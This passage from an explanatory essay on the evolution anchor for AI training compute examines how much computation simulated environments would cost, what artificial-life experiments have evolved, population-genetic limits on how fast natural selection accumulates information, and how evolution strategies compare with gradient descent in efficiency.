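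Even a small r could push the forecast date back. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for training, based partly on how quickly neural networks had become more efficient. Physics simulators may improve more slowly. If they do, the environment will take up a growing share of the computation in a rerun.

### How simple could the world be?

Sempere proposed settling the question by working out the least detailed world in which natural selection might still produce intelligent life, then calculating how much computation it would take to simulate that world.

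Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment. They spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest sufficient world and another five studying how much computation existing simulators use, then gave up. One difficulty was that a rerun would involve far more interactions than any existing simulation, and they couldn't tell how the required computation would grow. They also considered simulating only as much detail as the human ancestor with the sharpest sight or hearing could perceive, but this would leave out microbes and other organisms too small to see that still affected how our ancestors evolved.

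They stopped mainly because the project seemed to defeat the purpose of the anchor. The evolutionary total is attractive because evolution actually happened. If you replace the Earth with a smaller world and a smaller population, you're relying on a guess about what might be enough to produce intelligence rather than on what it took.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants an upper bound. A full copy of nature is the only environment known to have produced human intelligence, and simulating one would take more computation than anyone could supply. Any feasible simulation therefore relies on a judgement that the parts of nature it leaves out didn't matter.

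Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating an environment with complete microphysical accuracy would take an infeasible amount of computation, but they consider it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. Ancestral environments selected for fast instincts and sharp eyesight as well as thought, while a purpose-built environment could select for abstract reasoning and general problem-solving instead. They point to programs that already work in very simple worlds, such as theorem provers, which deal only with mathematical symbols.

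Shulman and Bostrom also considered giving the evolving minds robot bodies in the real world, which would remove the need to simulate physics. But the robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild, and evolution would proceed no faster than real time. They estimate that repeating important developments with robots large enough to see could take millions of years.

A purpose-built environment sounds plausible, but like other shortcuts it makes the argument depend on engineers' insight, because the designer has to know which tasks lead towards general intelligence and in what order.

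### What simulators cost

Programs that simulate solid bodies are now very fast. Genesis is a physics simulator released in December 2024. Its developers reported that one consumer graphics card could simulate a robot arm at 43 million steps a second, or 430,000 times faster than real time. The card performs at most about 8×10^13 FLOP/s, so each simulated second takes about 2×10^8 FLOP. At that rate, r would be about 20,000 for a nematode, 2 for an ant and 0.04 for a fish.

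The robot arm barely moved in that test, and critics pointed out that a busier scene runs much more slowly. An arm is also easier to simulate than a worm in soil, because it has a few rigid parts, while a worm is soft and touches grains and water all along its body. The figure is therefore closer to a minimum for realistic physics. It still suggests that simulating bodies needn't take up most of the computation in a rerun restricted to fish and larger animals.

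A learned world model can also produce an environment. This kind of neural network learns from video what usually happens next, so it can generate the next image without calculating the physics. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates 24 images a second of scenes that a user can walk around in, and the scenes stay consistent for a few minutes.

If such a model had ten billion parameters and built each image from 1,000 patches, it would need about 2×10^13 FLOP per image, or 5×10^14 FLOP/s at 25 images per second. That is half of Cotra's figure for a human brain and 50 billion times her figure for a nematode. These sizes are guesses, but any network that can draw convincing scenery will be much larger than a worm's brain. The model would also have to keep its world consistent for more than a few minutes, because animals take longer than that to raise offspring.

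### What has evolved in artificial worlds

Artificial life is the study of programs that reproduce, mutate and compete. In Tierra, a system the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the organisms were short programs that copied themselves in a computer's memory. Ray started it with an 80-instruction program he had written. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared, which reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code, followed by programs that resisted or exploited the parasites.

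These relationships evolved without anyone designing them, which is impressive for such a simple world. But the programs mostly evolved to copy themselves faster, often by becoming shorter, and Tierra didn't produce increasingly complex organisms. A program's environment consisted almost entirely of other programs, so a program that could copy itself quickly and avoid exploitation had little left to gain.

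In Avida, a later system, organisms earned extra processing time by performing logical operations on numbers. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, tested whether the hardest of these operations, EQU, could evolve. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when only EQU did.

The comparison supports both sides of the argument about environments. Shulman and Bostrom's idea of a purpose-built environment worked, since a series of rewards made a difficult ability reachable in a world far simpler than nature. But this depended on the experimenters knowing which simpler operations would be useful steps towards EQU, and nobody knows the corresponding steps for general intelligence.

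Neither system is much evidence of what 10^41 FLOP would achieve. Each Avida run had 3,600 organisms and executed about 10^10 of their instructions. Even if each instruction took thousands of real operations, that is a minute fraction of 10^41. Later experiments have run for longer, but no artificial-life system has clearly kept producing new kinds of complexity as life on Earth has. These systems may need more computation, a richer world, or a better way of encoding organisms. If the problem is the world or the encoding, running the same program for longer won't help.

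A team that included Agrim Gupta of Stanford University tested how richer worlds affected simulated creatures called unimals. The creatures' bodies evolved, but each creature had to learn to use its body from scratch. Some populations evolved on flat ground and others on bumpy ground. In the hardest world, the creatures also had to push a cube to a target. *Virtual critters evolve bodies that help them learn*, in Science News Explores, reports that one of them evolved two hand-like limbs for this task.

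When the team moved the unimals to new tasks, the bodies that had evolved in more complex worlds generally made learning easier. This is some evidence for Lin's first requirement, because a richer environment produced a more general ability. The team's paper, *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), also shows how small such experiments are. A typical run tested 4,000 bodies over about ten generations. Each body practiced for five million steps, and the whole run took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

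DeepMind used a much larger variety of tasks in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A program generated simple three-dimensional worlds and games, such as finding an object or hiding from an opponent, and adjusted the mixture as the agents improved. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps and played about 700,000 different games. The agents could often handle games they hadn't seen, including forms of hide and seek. But all the games took place in the same kind of world, and the agents learned mainly by gradient-based training rather than natural selection.

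*Evolving the Behavior of Machines* (Mouret, 2020) describes how some research on artificial evolution has moved from microevolution, which improves one design for one task, to macroevolution, which fills many niches with very different designs. Macroevolution is closer to what happened on Earth. It also makes a rich environment more important, because a world with few niches can't support much variety.

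### Choosing which brains to search

Lin's second requirement is harder to express in FLOP. A program can find only the designs that its encoding allows. If engineers represent every brain as one type of network, and intelligence needs something that this type can't do, no amount of computation will produce intelligence.

Lin wrote that evolution searched a larger space than the algorithms of 2020 did, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". She gave several examples, which Ahuja and Schmidt quote. Signals in the brain travel in both directions between regions, and feedback is central to some theories of intelligence. The rules for how a brain's state changes from moment to moment seem more complicated than those of artificial networks. Brains also change their structure during life, while an artificial network's structure is usually fixed before training begins.

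She suggested estimating the size of the space and then how much computation it would take to search it. The computation needed to try every design is an upper bound, but one too large to be useful. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so there are about 91,000 possible one-way connections between them. Each could be present or absent, which gives around 10^27,000 possible wiring diagrams. Neither 10^41 nor 10^60 FLOP would be enough to try a noticeable fraction of them.

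Evolution didn't try all of these diagrams either. Any two of them differ by at most 91,000 connections, so a search that improved with every change could get from one to the other quite quickly. Finding the good designs depends on whether a path of small improvements leads to them, and we can infer very little about that from the number of designs. The path depends on how the encoding turns a mutation into a change in the brain.

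The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to list the brain's 10^14 or more synapses individually. Instead, cells with the same genes divide, move and respond to one another until they form a brain. Levin (2023), in *Darwin’s agential materials*, calls this layer of developmental physiology between genes and anatomy a critical aspect of evolution. This layer can change what a mutation does. A small genetic change might enlarge a whole region of the brain and leave it working, whereas a random change to a wiring diagram would probably just do damage.

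A rerun would have to simulate development, which could take a lot of computation, or replace it with an artificial encoding that works about as well. Cotra's total doesn't include the computation for either. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report, describes evolution as a promising route to general intelligence because nobody needs a complete picture of how to build an intelligent agent, but it also urges caution about emphasising how simple evolution is. Someone running an evolutionary search still needs an encoding that can reach the final design, even without knowing that design in advance.

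How much this weakens the upper bound depends on whether you think existing architectures leave out something essential. A reply to *A Review of the Bio Anchors Report* describes the disagreement as a matter of intuition. The replier reads Lin as giving about a 50% chance that the brain has a special architecture outside the space of current algorithms that we would fail to find even with 10^44 FLOP. Cotra gives about 10%, and the replier considers even 5% generous.

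AI progress since 2022 favours the lower figures, because architectures similar to those of 2020 can now do far more than they could then. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a method can improve for a long time and still lack something. It is also evidence about neural networks, and doesn't show that anyone could specify the search space for a rerun of evolution.

### Training on human text

Language models don't need a simulated world because they learn from records of the real one. In the first stage of training, a model reads a passage and predicts the next word or part of a word. The passage already contains the right answer, so the computer only has to look it up and adjust the model's parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 6×10^11 FLOP for each word or part of a word, while reading that text from storage takes almost none, so r is practically zero for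 this kind of training.

Engineers who train AI on human writing don't have to simulate an environment, because the writers lived in a world with realistic physics, other minds and several billion years of history, and recorded some of what they noticed. Evolution didn't have to simulate its environment either. The writing also contains the results of human thinking, which were not available to evolution.

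The main limitation of a record, such as old text, is that it can't show what would happen if a model tried something nobody has tried. The first version of AlphaGo began by imitating strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Self-play was practical because a computer can work out the result of a move in Go almost instantly.

Companies now give language models similar practice on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each piece of text and writes 10,000 pieces to solve a programming problem, it performs about 2×10^15 FLOP. Testing the solution for ten seconds on a processor that runs at 10^11 FLOP/s takes up to 10^12 FLOP, so r is about 0.0005. The computation outside the model would be much greater for skills that need a realistic physical world or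 long interactions with people, and some of those can't be sped up at all.

The environment objection gives little reason to raise an estimate of training compute for models trained mostly on text and checkable problems. It remains a strong objection to using 10^41 FLOP as an estimate of the compute needed for a literal rerun, which would need surroundings, bodies and a workable encoding of brains.

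Switching to text doesn't fully answer the objection to the upper bound, because evolution shows only that a search in a rich physical world can produce human intelligence. No animal became intelligent by predicting human writing, so the evidence that this could work comes from what language models have already learned to do.

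## How fast can natural selection accumulate useful information?

Natural selection gets far less feedback than language model training, which can compare a prediction with the right answer at every word. A nematode performs about 10^10 FLOP in its lifetime, but selection acts only on how many offspring the nematode leaves.

DNA also doesn't record what an animal learns during its life. A fox that learns to avoid traps may live longer and have more cubs, and the cubs may inherit genes that make them quick learners, but they still have to learn about traps for themselves. So 10^41 FLOP of neural computation could add very little information to the genome. The amount depends on how fast selection can accumulate information, which biologists have debated since the 1950s.

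### Deaths per gene and bits per generation

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for a better version of a gene to replace a worse one. Animals with the worse version have to die, or fail to reproduce, more often than the others until none are left. When selection is stronger, the replacement takes fewer generations but more animals die in each, so the total hardly changes. Haldane estimated the total at about 30 times the number of animals in one generation. If a tenth of each generation dies for this reason, the replacement takes about 300 generations, a rate the biologist Nunney describes as a long-term limit.

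The limit is less strict than it looks. Kimura and Crow report in *Natural selection and gene substitution* that the mathematician William Feller thought the number of deaths needed to replace a gene might be much lower than Haldane calculated, because Haldane had neglected how the population changes along the way. A single death can also help to replace several inferior genes at once if the animal carried all of them.

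Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) expressed the limit in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Kimura measured genetic information by how unlikely the result of selection would be by chance, so a result with a probability of 1 in 1,024 represents 10 bits. He found that selection accumulates information in proportion to the fitness a population loses while better genes replace worse ones. His estimate of that loss, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits per generation.

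Kimura estimated that, at that rate, higher animals have gained about 10^8 bits (about 12 megabytes) since the Cambrian period began some 500 million years ago. That total covers all of their improvements, including those to their brains.

### MacKay's case for sex

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which sexual reproduction makes selection far faster. Each animal has a genome of G sites, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles every generation, then the less fit half dies.

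Suppose first that there is no sex. Each child copies one parent, and every site has a small probability m of flipping from good to bad or from bad to good. If a fraction f of the sites is already good, the gain per generation works out as follows:

1. A child has about mG mutations. When more than half the sites are good, most mutations do harm, and they lower average fitness by (2f − 1)mG.
2. Mutation also makes the children differ. Once the population has settled down, keeping the fitter half raises average fitness by about √(mG).
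3. The net gain is therefore √(mG) − (2f − 1)mG.
4. At the best possible mutation rate, this equals 1/(4(2f − 1)).

If three-quarters of the sites are good, the gain is half a site per generation, regardless of the genome's length, G. A higher mutation rate would give selection more variation to act on, but the extra harmful mutations would outweigh the benefit.

With sex, a child takes each site from one of its two parents at random. This shuffling creates new variety each generation without lowering the average number of good sites. If the sites are independent, fitness (the number of good sites) has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)G), where G is the number of sites and f is the fraction that are good. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is about 0.4√G when half the sites are good.

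For a genome of 10^8 sites, that is about 4,000 sites in one generation. Going from half good to nearly all good would take roughly 2√G, or 20,000, generations, compared with 50 million at one site per generation. A more careful calculation, which accounts for the genetic variation that selection removes, gives a somewhat slower rate. The population must also be large enough that good versions don't disappear by chance.

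### Worden's objection

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, Worden (2022) calls MacKay's additive fitness absurd. Under Worden's own limit, published in 1995, a species in which each couple has N offspring can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, with or without sex. Four offspring allow one bit, and sixteen allow three. The limit applies to all the animal's traits combined, and counts only information that shows up in its body or behaviour.

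His main argument against MacKay is that the parts of an organism depend on each other. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme doesn't work, however good the other enzymes are. He says fitness is at the very least a product of many terms, which is zero if any term is zero.

Calculating fitness as a product of gene effects isn't by itself a problem for MacKay's model, because the model depends only on which half of the population is fitter, and multiplying positive numbers gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. Worden's objection applies when the benefit of one gene depends on having another, as it often does when something new evolves. MacKay's model is better suited to adjusting a design that already works, since many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects.

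Worden also gives an example in which a new trait needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. He divides the trait into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth a 2% advantage. One animal in 16 has the right combination for the first stage by chance, and that combination takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which gives a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. But this assumes that the stages spread one after another. If each stage were useful without the others, sex would let them spread at the same time and bring them together in the same animals.

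### A bound that covers both

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that helps to explain the disagreement. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes away from what mutation and chance would produce. If selection fixes one particular DNA letter out of four at each of n sites, for example, the genome gains 2n bits. The limit is:

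Bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is now the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies between individuals. If half the population has no offspring and the other half reproduces equally, C is 1.

The N in this formula could make the limit thousands of times higher than Kimura's or Worden's. How close a species gets to it depends on how strong selection is at each site. A single copy of a gene is guaranteed to take over at once only if no other individual reproduces, and the population then gains just one bit per unit of C. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit, because less of it affects how quickly a gene spreads and more of it affects whether the gene spreads at all. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura and Worden found stricter limits because they left out chance.

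One simulation, of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each, shows how the effects of weak selection can add up across sites. A good version of a site raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits of information at each site, too little to determine which version an individual would have, but it maintained 88 bits across all the sites, with very little variation in fitness.

For a population of 10,000 with C at 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a species could gain 6×10^8 bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

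### FLOP per bit

We can use these rates to roughly estimate how much neural computation accompanied each bit in the human genome. Worden estimates that animals have gone through 100 million generations in 500 million years. At that rate, there have been 120 million generations in the 600 million years since the first neurons.

The genome's size also limits the total, since its three billion pairs of letters can hold at most 6×10^9 bits. Hledík and colleagues report that less than 15% of the genome is under detectable selection, which lowers the cap to 9×10^8 bits. Rands and colleagues' 2014 study, which they cite, puts the share at 8.2%, or about 5×10^8 bits. Both figures are rough. They could be too high because many of the selected sites allow more than one letter, or too low because weakly selected sites in the rest of the genome could hold a good deal of information.

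Dividing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by the number of bits gives:

| Bits gained per generation | Bits in 1.2×10^8 generations | Bits after the cap | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Worden's illustration for the brain alone) | 1.2×10^7 | 1.2×10^7 | 8×10^33 |
| 1 (rough limit without sex, or under strong selection) | 1.2×10^8 | 1.2×10^8 | 8×10^32 |
| 600 (Hledík and colleagues' hypothetical case) | 7×10^10 | 9×10^8 | 10^32 |
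| 10,000 (√G for MacKay's model with 10^8 sites) | 10^12 | 9×10^8 | 10^32 |

The cap makes the dispute between MacKay and Worden less important here. At 10,000 bits per generation, one of the faster rates, animals would reach the cap in only 90,000 generations. Shorter generations would make the cap matter even more. If our early ancestors reproduced every month for most of the period, even one bit per generation would be enough to reach it.

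Mutation might impose a lower cap, because selection has to keep removing harmful changes. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that this limits the meaningful part of human DNA to 25 megabytes, or 2×10^8 bits. He then added that a simple simulation with sexual reproduction had failed to match his result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that how much information selection could support was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues give the same relationship for weak selection in populations where mutations are common. They also suggest that genome size is a tighter limit than mutation in typical populations, so Yudkowsky's figure probably isn't a firm ceiling.

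A ratio of 10^32 FLOP per bit is about a hundred million times the computation that one human brain performs by age 32. If the bit counts are upper bounds, the real ratio is higher. This is good evidence that nearly all the computation in Cotra's total left no separate trace in our genes, and that a search that learned more from each trial could need much less computation.

But the ratio isn't the price of a bit. Plants have gained genetic information without any neurons, so their ratio is zero.

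The ratio also divides the computation of all animals by the information in one species, even though other species were accumulating information in their own genomes at the same time. Using the much smaller estimate of 10^35 FLOP for human ancestors alone lowers the ratio to between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP per bit. Engineers cannot use either version to work out how much computation an AI system needs, because some bits matter far more than others and nobody knows how many bits an equally capable machine would require.

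Worden thinks human brains can contain very little new design, because they expanded rapidly for only about two million years, less than 1% of the history of animal brains. He gives this period as 10,000 generations, but that would make each generation 200 years long. With 20-year generations, there would be 100,000, and his rate of a tenth of a bit per generation would give 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte. If he is right, most of what evolution had to discover for human intelligence was already present in other primates. But this conclusion depends on his lower rate, since the limit in Hledík and colleagues' hypothetical case would allow 60 million bits in the same time.

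### Valiant's theory of evolvability

Counting bits does not show whether selection can find a particular design. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) treated evolution as a restricted form of learning and asked which mechanisms can evolve in populations of realistic size in a realistic time, and which are too complex.

In his theory, an organism has a rule for responding to its circumstances, and there is an ideal rule that would always give the best response. The organism's score is the share of situations in which it responds correctly minus the share in which it responds incorrectly. Each generation tries a limited number of mutated rules. If any score clearly better than the current rule, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutated rule that scores about the same may replace it. A type of rule is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal without the number of generations,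 the number of mutants or the computation growing too quickly as the problem gets larger.

Selection depends only on a rule's overall score, not on which responses were wrong, and this makes some rules impossible to evolve efficiently. Suppose there are 100 switches, and the right response depends on whether an odd number of switches in some particular group are on. If all settings are equally likely, a rule that uses any other group is right exactly half the time, even if that group differs from the correct one by only one switch. Selection therefore can't favor rules that are closer to the correct one, and there are about 10^30 possible groups. A learner who sees individual settings with their correct responses can find the group by algebra from slightly more than 100 examples.

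Other rules are much easier to evolve. Valiant showed that selection can evolve rules such as "respond only if switches A, C and D are all on" when all switch settings are equally likely. Adding a switch to the rule or removing one can improve the score, so selection can reach the right rule through a series of small improvements.

Feldman and Valiant warn against looking for a mystical power in evolution just because its results are spectacular. In Valiant's theory, an ordinary learning algorithm can efficiently find anything that evolution can, but the reverse isn't true. This supports treating evolution as an upper bound, provided the learner gets suitable examples. Engineers' evolution strategies don't have this advantage because, like evolution, they learn only from scores.

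The theory doesn't give a number of FLOP, and nobody knows what type of rule describes a brain. A process can also count as efficient and still need an enormous amount of computation. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, say the framework is still largely untested by experiment. They built a genetic algorithm that follows Valiant's model and tried it on six types of rule with yes-or-no inputs, all far simpler than anything an animal does.

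### Could evolution improve its own search?

Evolution can also change how mutations affect an organism. Sex, for example, changed how genes combine and, if MacKay is right, made selection much faster. Baum emphasised another example, the early organisation of the genome, which he thought made later mutations more likely to produce something useful.

In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel grew extra eyes on the wings, legs and antennae of fruit flies by switching on a single gene in those tissues. The gene starts a developmental program that involves many other genes. Because the program is modular, or fairly self-contained, a small genetic change can move or copy a complicated structure without the structure having to evolve again from nothing.

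Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry developed a broader version of this idea in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), comparing the evolution of developmental systems with learning in neural networks. Selection can strengthen connections between genes whose effects have been useful together, much as learning strengthens connections between neurons. Later mutations then tend to change those effects together, including in combinations that selection has never tested. This works without foresight, but only if new environments have something in common with old ones, just as a learner can generalise only if new problems resemble the examples.

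Yudkowsky claimed that a mammalian gene pool gains at most one bit per generation. Johnson, a reader, suggested in response that mechanisms for using existing DNA in new ways might make a single adaptation worth megabytes. This seems to confuse the size of an adaptation's effect with the amount of new information it adds. Worden describes moles that lose their eyes but keep the genes for them. Their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations, but the information would have come from much earlier selection.

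A better search can therefore make each new bit more useful without exceeding the limits on how many bits selection can add. For the evolution anchor, this means the average over 600 million years may be a poor guide to how productive the search was at any one time.

Brains may have improved the search as well. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this in 1987 with animals whose brains had 20 switches. Only one of the roughly one million possible combinations helped an animal reproduce, so without learning, animals that came close had no advantage. They then let genes leave some switches open, and each animal could try up to 1,000 combinations during its life. About three animals in the first population of 1,000 had no switch fixed wrongly, so they had a chance of learning the correct combination. Those that learned it sooner had more offspring, and genes for the correct settings spread.

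The animals in the model never passed on what they learned, but their learning let selection favor genes that were only partly right. Some of the computation in the evolutionary total probably helped selection in this way, but we can't tell how much from a model with 20 switches and one correct answer.

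## How much less efficient are evolution strategies than gradient descent?

Evolution strategies (ES) are training methods that, like natural selection, learn only from scores. They change a network's parameters at random, score the results and move the parameters towards the changes that scored better. Most neural networks learn instead by gradient descent, which calculates how each parameter affects the error and adjusts all of them at once. Researchers can train the same network both ways to measure how much more computation it takes to learn from scores alone.

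### The two update rules

Write θ for a network's d parameters and F(θ) for its score. The gradient, ∇F(θ), is a list of d slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the score rises as that parameter increases. Training repeats this step, where α sets the step size:

θ ← θ + α ∇F(θ)

People call this descent because they usually minimise an error rather than maximise a score. Backpropagation finds all the slopes by working backwards from the network's output. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) estimates that running a language model with P parameters takes about 2P FLOP for each word or part of a word, and that the backward pass takes another 4P. A complete gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs, however many parameters the network has.

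ES never computes those slopes. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version with three steps:

1. Draw n random perturbations, ε₁ to εₙ. Each is a list of d numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Score the n perturbed networks, Fᵢ = F(θ + σεᵢ), where σ sets the size of the perturbations.
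3. Update the parameters: θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ.

Perturbations with high scores get more weight in the sum, so the parameters move towards them. The sum estimates a gradient because of this identity, in which E means the average over all possible perturbations:

∇E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The left side is the slope of the average score near θ. Averaging smooths out sudden jumps, so ES can train a network on a score that has no useful slope of its own, such as whether the network won a game. If σ is small and n is very large, the estimate is close to the ordinary gradient.

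### One direction at a time

A simple example shows why n may need to be large. Suppose the error is L = ½(θ₁² + … + θ_d²), a round bowl whose lowest point is where every parameter is zero. The gradient is θ, so a single gradient step of the right size reaches the bottom, however many parameters there are.

ES with one perturbation measures the error at θ + σε and at θ − σε. Half the difference, divided by σ, is ε₁θ₁ + … + ε_dθ_d, which is the slope of the bowl along ε. This single number contains no information about the slopes in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to ε. The method can only move along ε, and in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to the one that leads to the bottom.

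If the step size is η, the average error after the step is:

L × (1 − 2η + η²(d + 2))

The best choice is η = 1/(d + 2), which lowers the error by a fraction 1/(d + 2). With a million parameters, halving the error takes about 690,000 pairs of measurements.

Pooling n pairs before each update lowers the error by a fraction n/(n + d + 1). When n is much smaller than d, this is about as much progress as n separate updates would make, so pooling doesn't reduce the total number of measurements, but it lets many processors take them at the same time.

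ES also needs more steps as the number of parameters grows on problems other than the bowl. Salimans and colleagues cite a result by Nesterov and Spokoiny that, for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) cites lower bounds showing that methods that use only scores can't avoid some dependence on dimension without additional assumptions.

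### When extra parameters are free

One such assumption is that most directions don't matter much. If the error in the example depended on only k of the d parameters, perturbing the others would not change it, and the best step would lower the error by 1/(k + 2) instead of 1/(d + 2). Adding irrelevant parameters would therefore not increase the number of measurements needed.

For any quadratic bowl, round or stretched, the number of pairs that ES needs to match one ideal gradient step works out as:

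(sum of the curvatures in all directions ÷ curvature along the gradient) + 2

Ignoring the 2, this is the effective dimension of the problem. It equals d for a round bowl and can be far smaller if the bowl is nearly flat in most directions. The sum of the curvatures is called the "trace of the Hessian". *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* reports that several recent proofs replace the number of parameters with a quantity related to this trace.

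Salimans and colleagues give an example of how the two numbers can differ. If a model predicts y from some inputs, feeding it a second copy of every input doubles its number of parameters but makes the problem no harder.

There is some evidence that language models work like this. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) fine-tuned several medium-sized language models on two sentence-comparison tasks with methods that use only scores. These methods needed fewer steps to match gradient descent's accuracy when the model had a lower intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions that training needs. This held in some cases even when that model had more parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) makes a theoretical argument for the same conclusion, that the model's output matters rather than its number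 of parameters.

But all of these models had already learned a great deal before fine-tuning. A randomly connected network may have many more directions in which changing its weights affects performance.

### Games and walking robots

In these comparisons, an "efficient" method may be one that needs few samples (games played, questions attempted or examples read), little total FLOP, or little elapsed time. ES uses less FLOP per sample because it skips the backward pass, and it has an advantage on elapsed time because its processors hardly need to communicate. If each processor can reproduce the random numbers the others used, they only have to exchange scores.

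Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies (ES) to train networks to play Atari games. They compared the results with those of A3C, a gradient-based method of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). ES needed 3 to 10 times as much experience to match A3C's final performance on most games, but it took about a third of the computation for a given amount of experience, so its total FLOP was roughly one to three times A3C's. In another comparison, an hour of ES on many processors used about as much computation as a day of A3C, and ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28.

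On simulated robots, evolution strategies needed at most ten times as much data as TRPO, a gradient method. They trained a humanoid to walk in under ten minutes using 1,440 parallel workers.

These results surprised many researchers, but they don't contradict the calculation for the bowl, because the experiment compares two noisy estimates. In reinforcement learning, the gradient method also has to estimate the gradient, by trying random actions and working out from the final reward which of them helped. The noise in that estimate grows with the number of actions in a game. The noise in the ES estimate doesn't, because ES makes one random change at the start and keeps it for the whole game.

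The network's design also mattered. With some standard networks, random changes to the parameters produced players that chose the same action whatever was on the screen. This left ES with nothing to learn from until the team changed how the network scaled its internal signals.

Later in 2017, Such and colleagues tried a method closer to natural selection in *Deep Neuroevolution*. Their genetic algorithm mutated the highest-scoring networks without estimating a gradient. It evolved networks with over four million parameters that did well on Atari games and humanoid walking, and they suggested that following the gradient is sometimes not the best way to improve performance. That is plausible where gradient descent would get stuck, but it doesn't give a general ratio between the amounts of computation the two methods need.

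### With an exact gradient to compete against

*On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) removed the noise of reinforcement learning by using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each picture has a correct label, so the researchers could compute the exact gradient for any batch with backpropagation and compare it directly with the ES estimate.

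Their network had 3.3 million parameters, and each ES update used 10,000 perturbations. The correlation between the estimate and the true gradient averaged 3.9%, while the true gradients from two random batches of pictures had a correlation of 39%. The bowl calculation predicts about 5.5% for this many parameters and perturbations. The measured figure is probably lower partly because the researchers used raw scores, without the pairing that cancels some of the noise.

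After 2,000 updates, ES classified 96.99% of the test digits correctly, against 98.69% for gradient descent. When the researchers added noise to gradient descent until its correlation with the true gradient was as low as that of ES, the two learning curves were almost identical. In this experiment at least, ES behaved like gradient descent with a very noisy gradient.

Both methods used the same pictures, so in one sense they used equal numbers of samples. But each ES update took ten thousand forward runs, while each gradient descent update took the equivalent of three. ES therefore used about 3,300 times as many FLOP per update, and its result was still slightly worse.

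A factor of 3,300 is still a thousand times smaller than the number of parameters. If every direction had mattered equally, 10,000 perturbations would have achieved about 0.3% of the progress of an ideal gradient step. ES did much better than that. But MNIST is an easy task, and gradient descent may have learned most of it early, which would have given ES plenty of time to catch up.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. Ordinary ES uses graphics processors inefficiently because the processor must fetch a separate set of parameters for each perturbed network. The paper's method, EGGROLL, builds each perturbation of a layer from two short lists of numbers, so the networks can share most of the arithmetic. This makes training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES when the population is large.

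One experiment used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. The model's parameters were whole numbers from roughly −127 to 127, which makes ordinary backpropagation awkward. With 1,048,576 perturbations per update, the model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A conventional model of similar dimensions, trained by gradient descent with the same batch size, reached 3.58.

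So ES got a better result from the same amount of text, but it took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models also differed in architecture and numerical precision. GPU-hours may also understate the difference in FLOP, because running a small model on only 16 sequences leaves most of a GPU idle. If each perturbed network read one sequence per update, ES would do about a million forward passes per update, while gradient descent on 16 sequences would do work equivalent to 48, a ratio of about 20,000.

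Sarkar and colleagues also tried a population of two. It did much worse even with the same text, although populations of that size do work for fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

In 2023 Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, which fine-tunes language models with forward passes only. It picks one random direction, runs the model twice and updates the parameters along that direction. This saves a lot of memory, since backpropagation stores intermediate results from every layer. Sarkar and colleagues say that MeZO and similar methods perform comparably to full fine-tuning.

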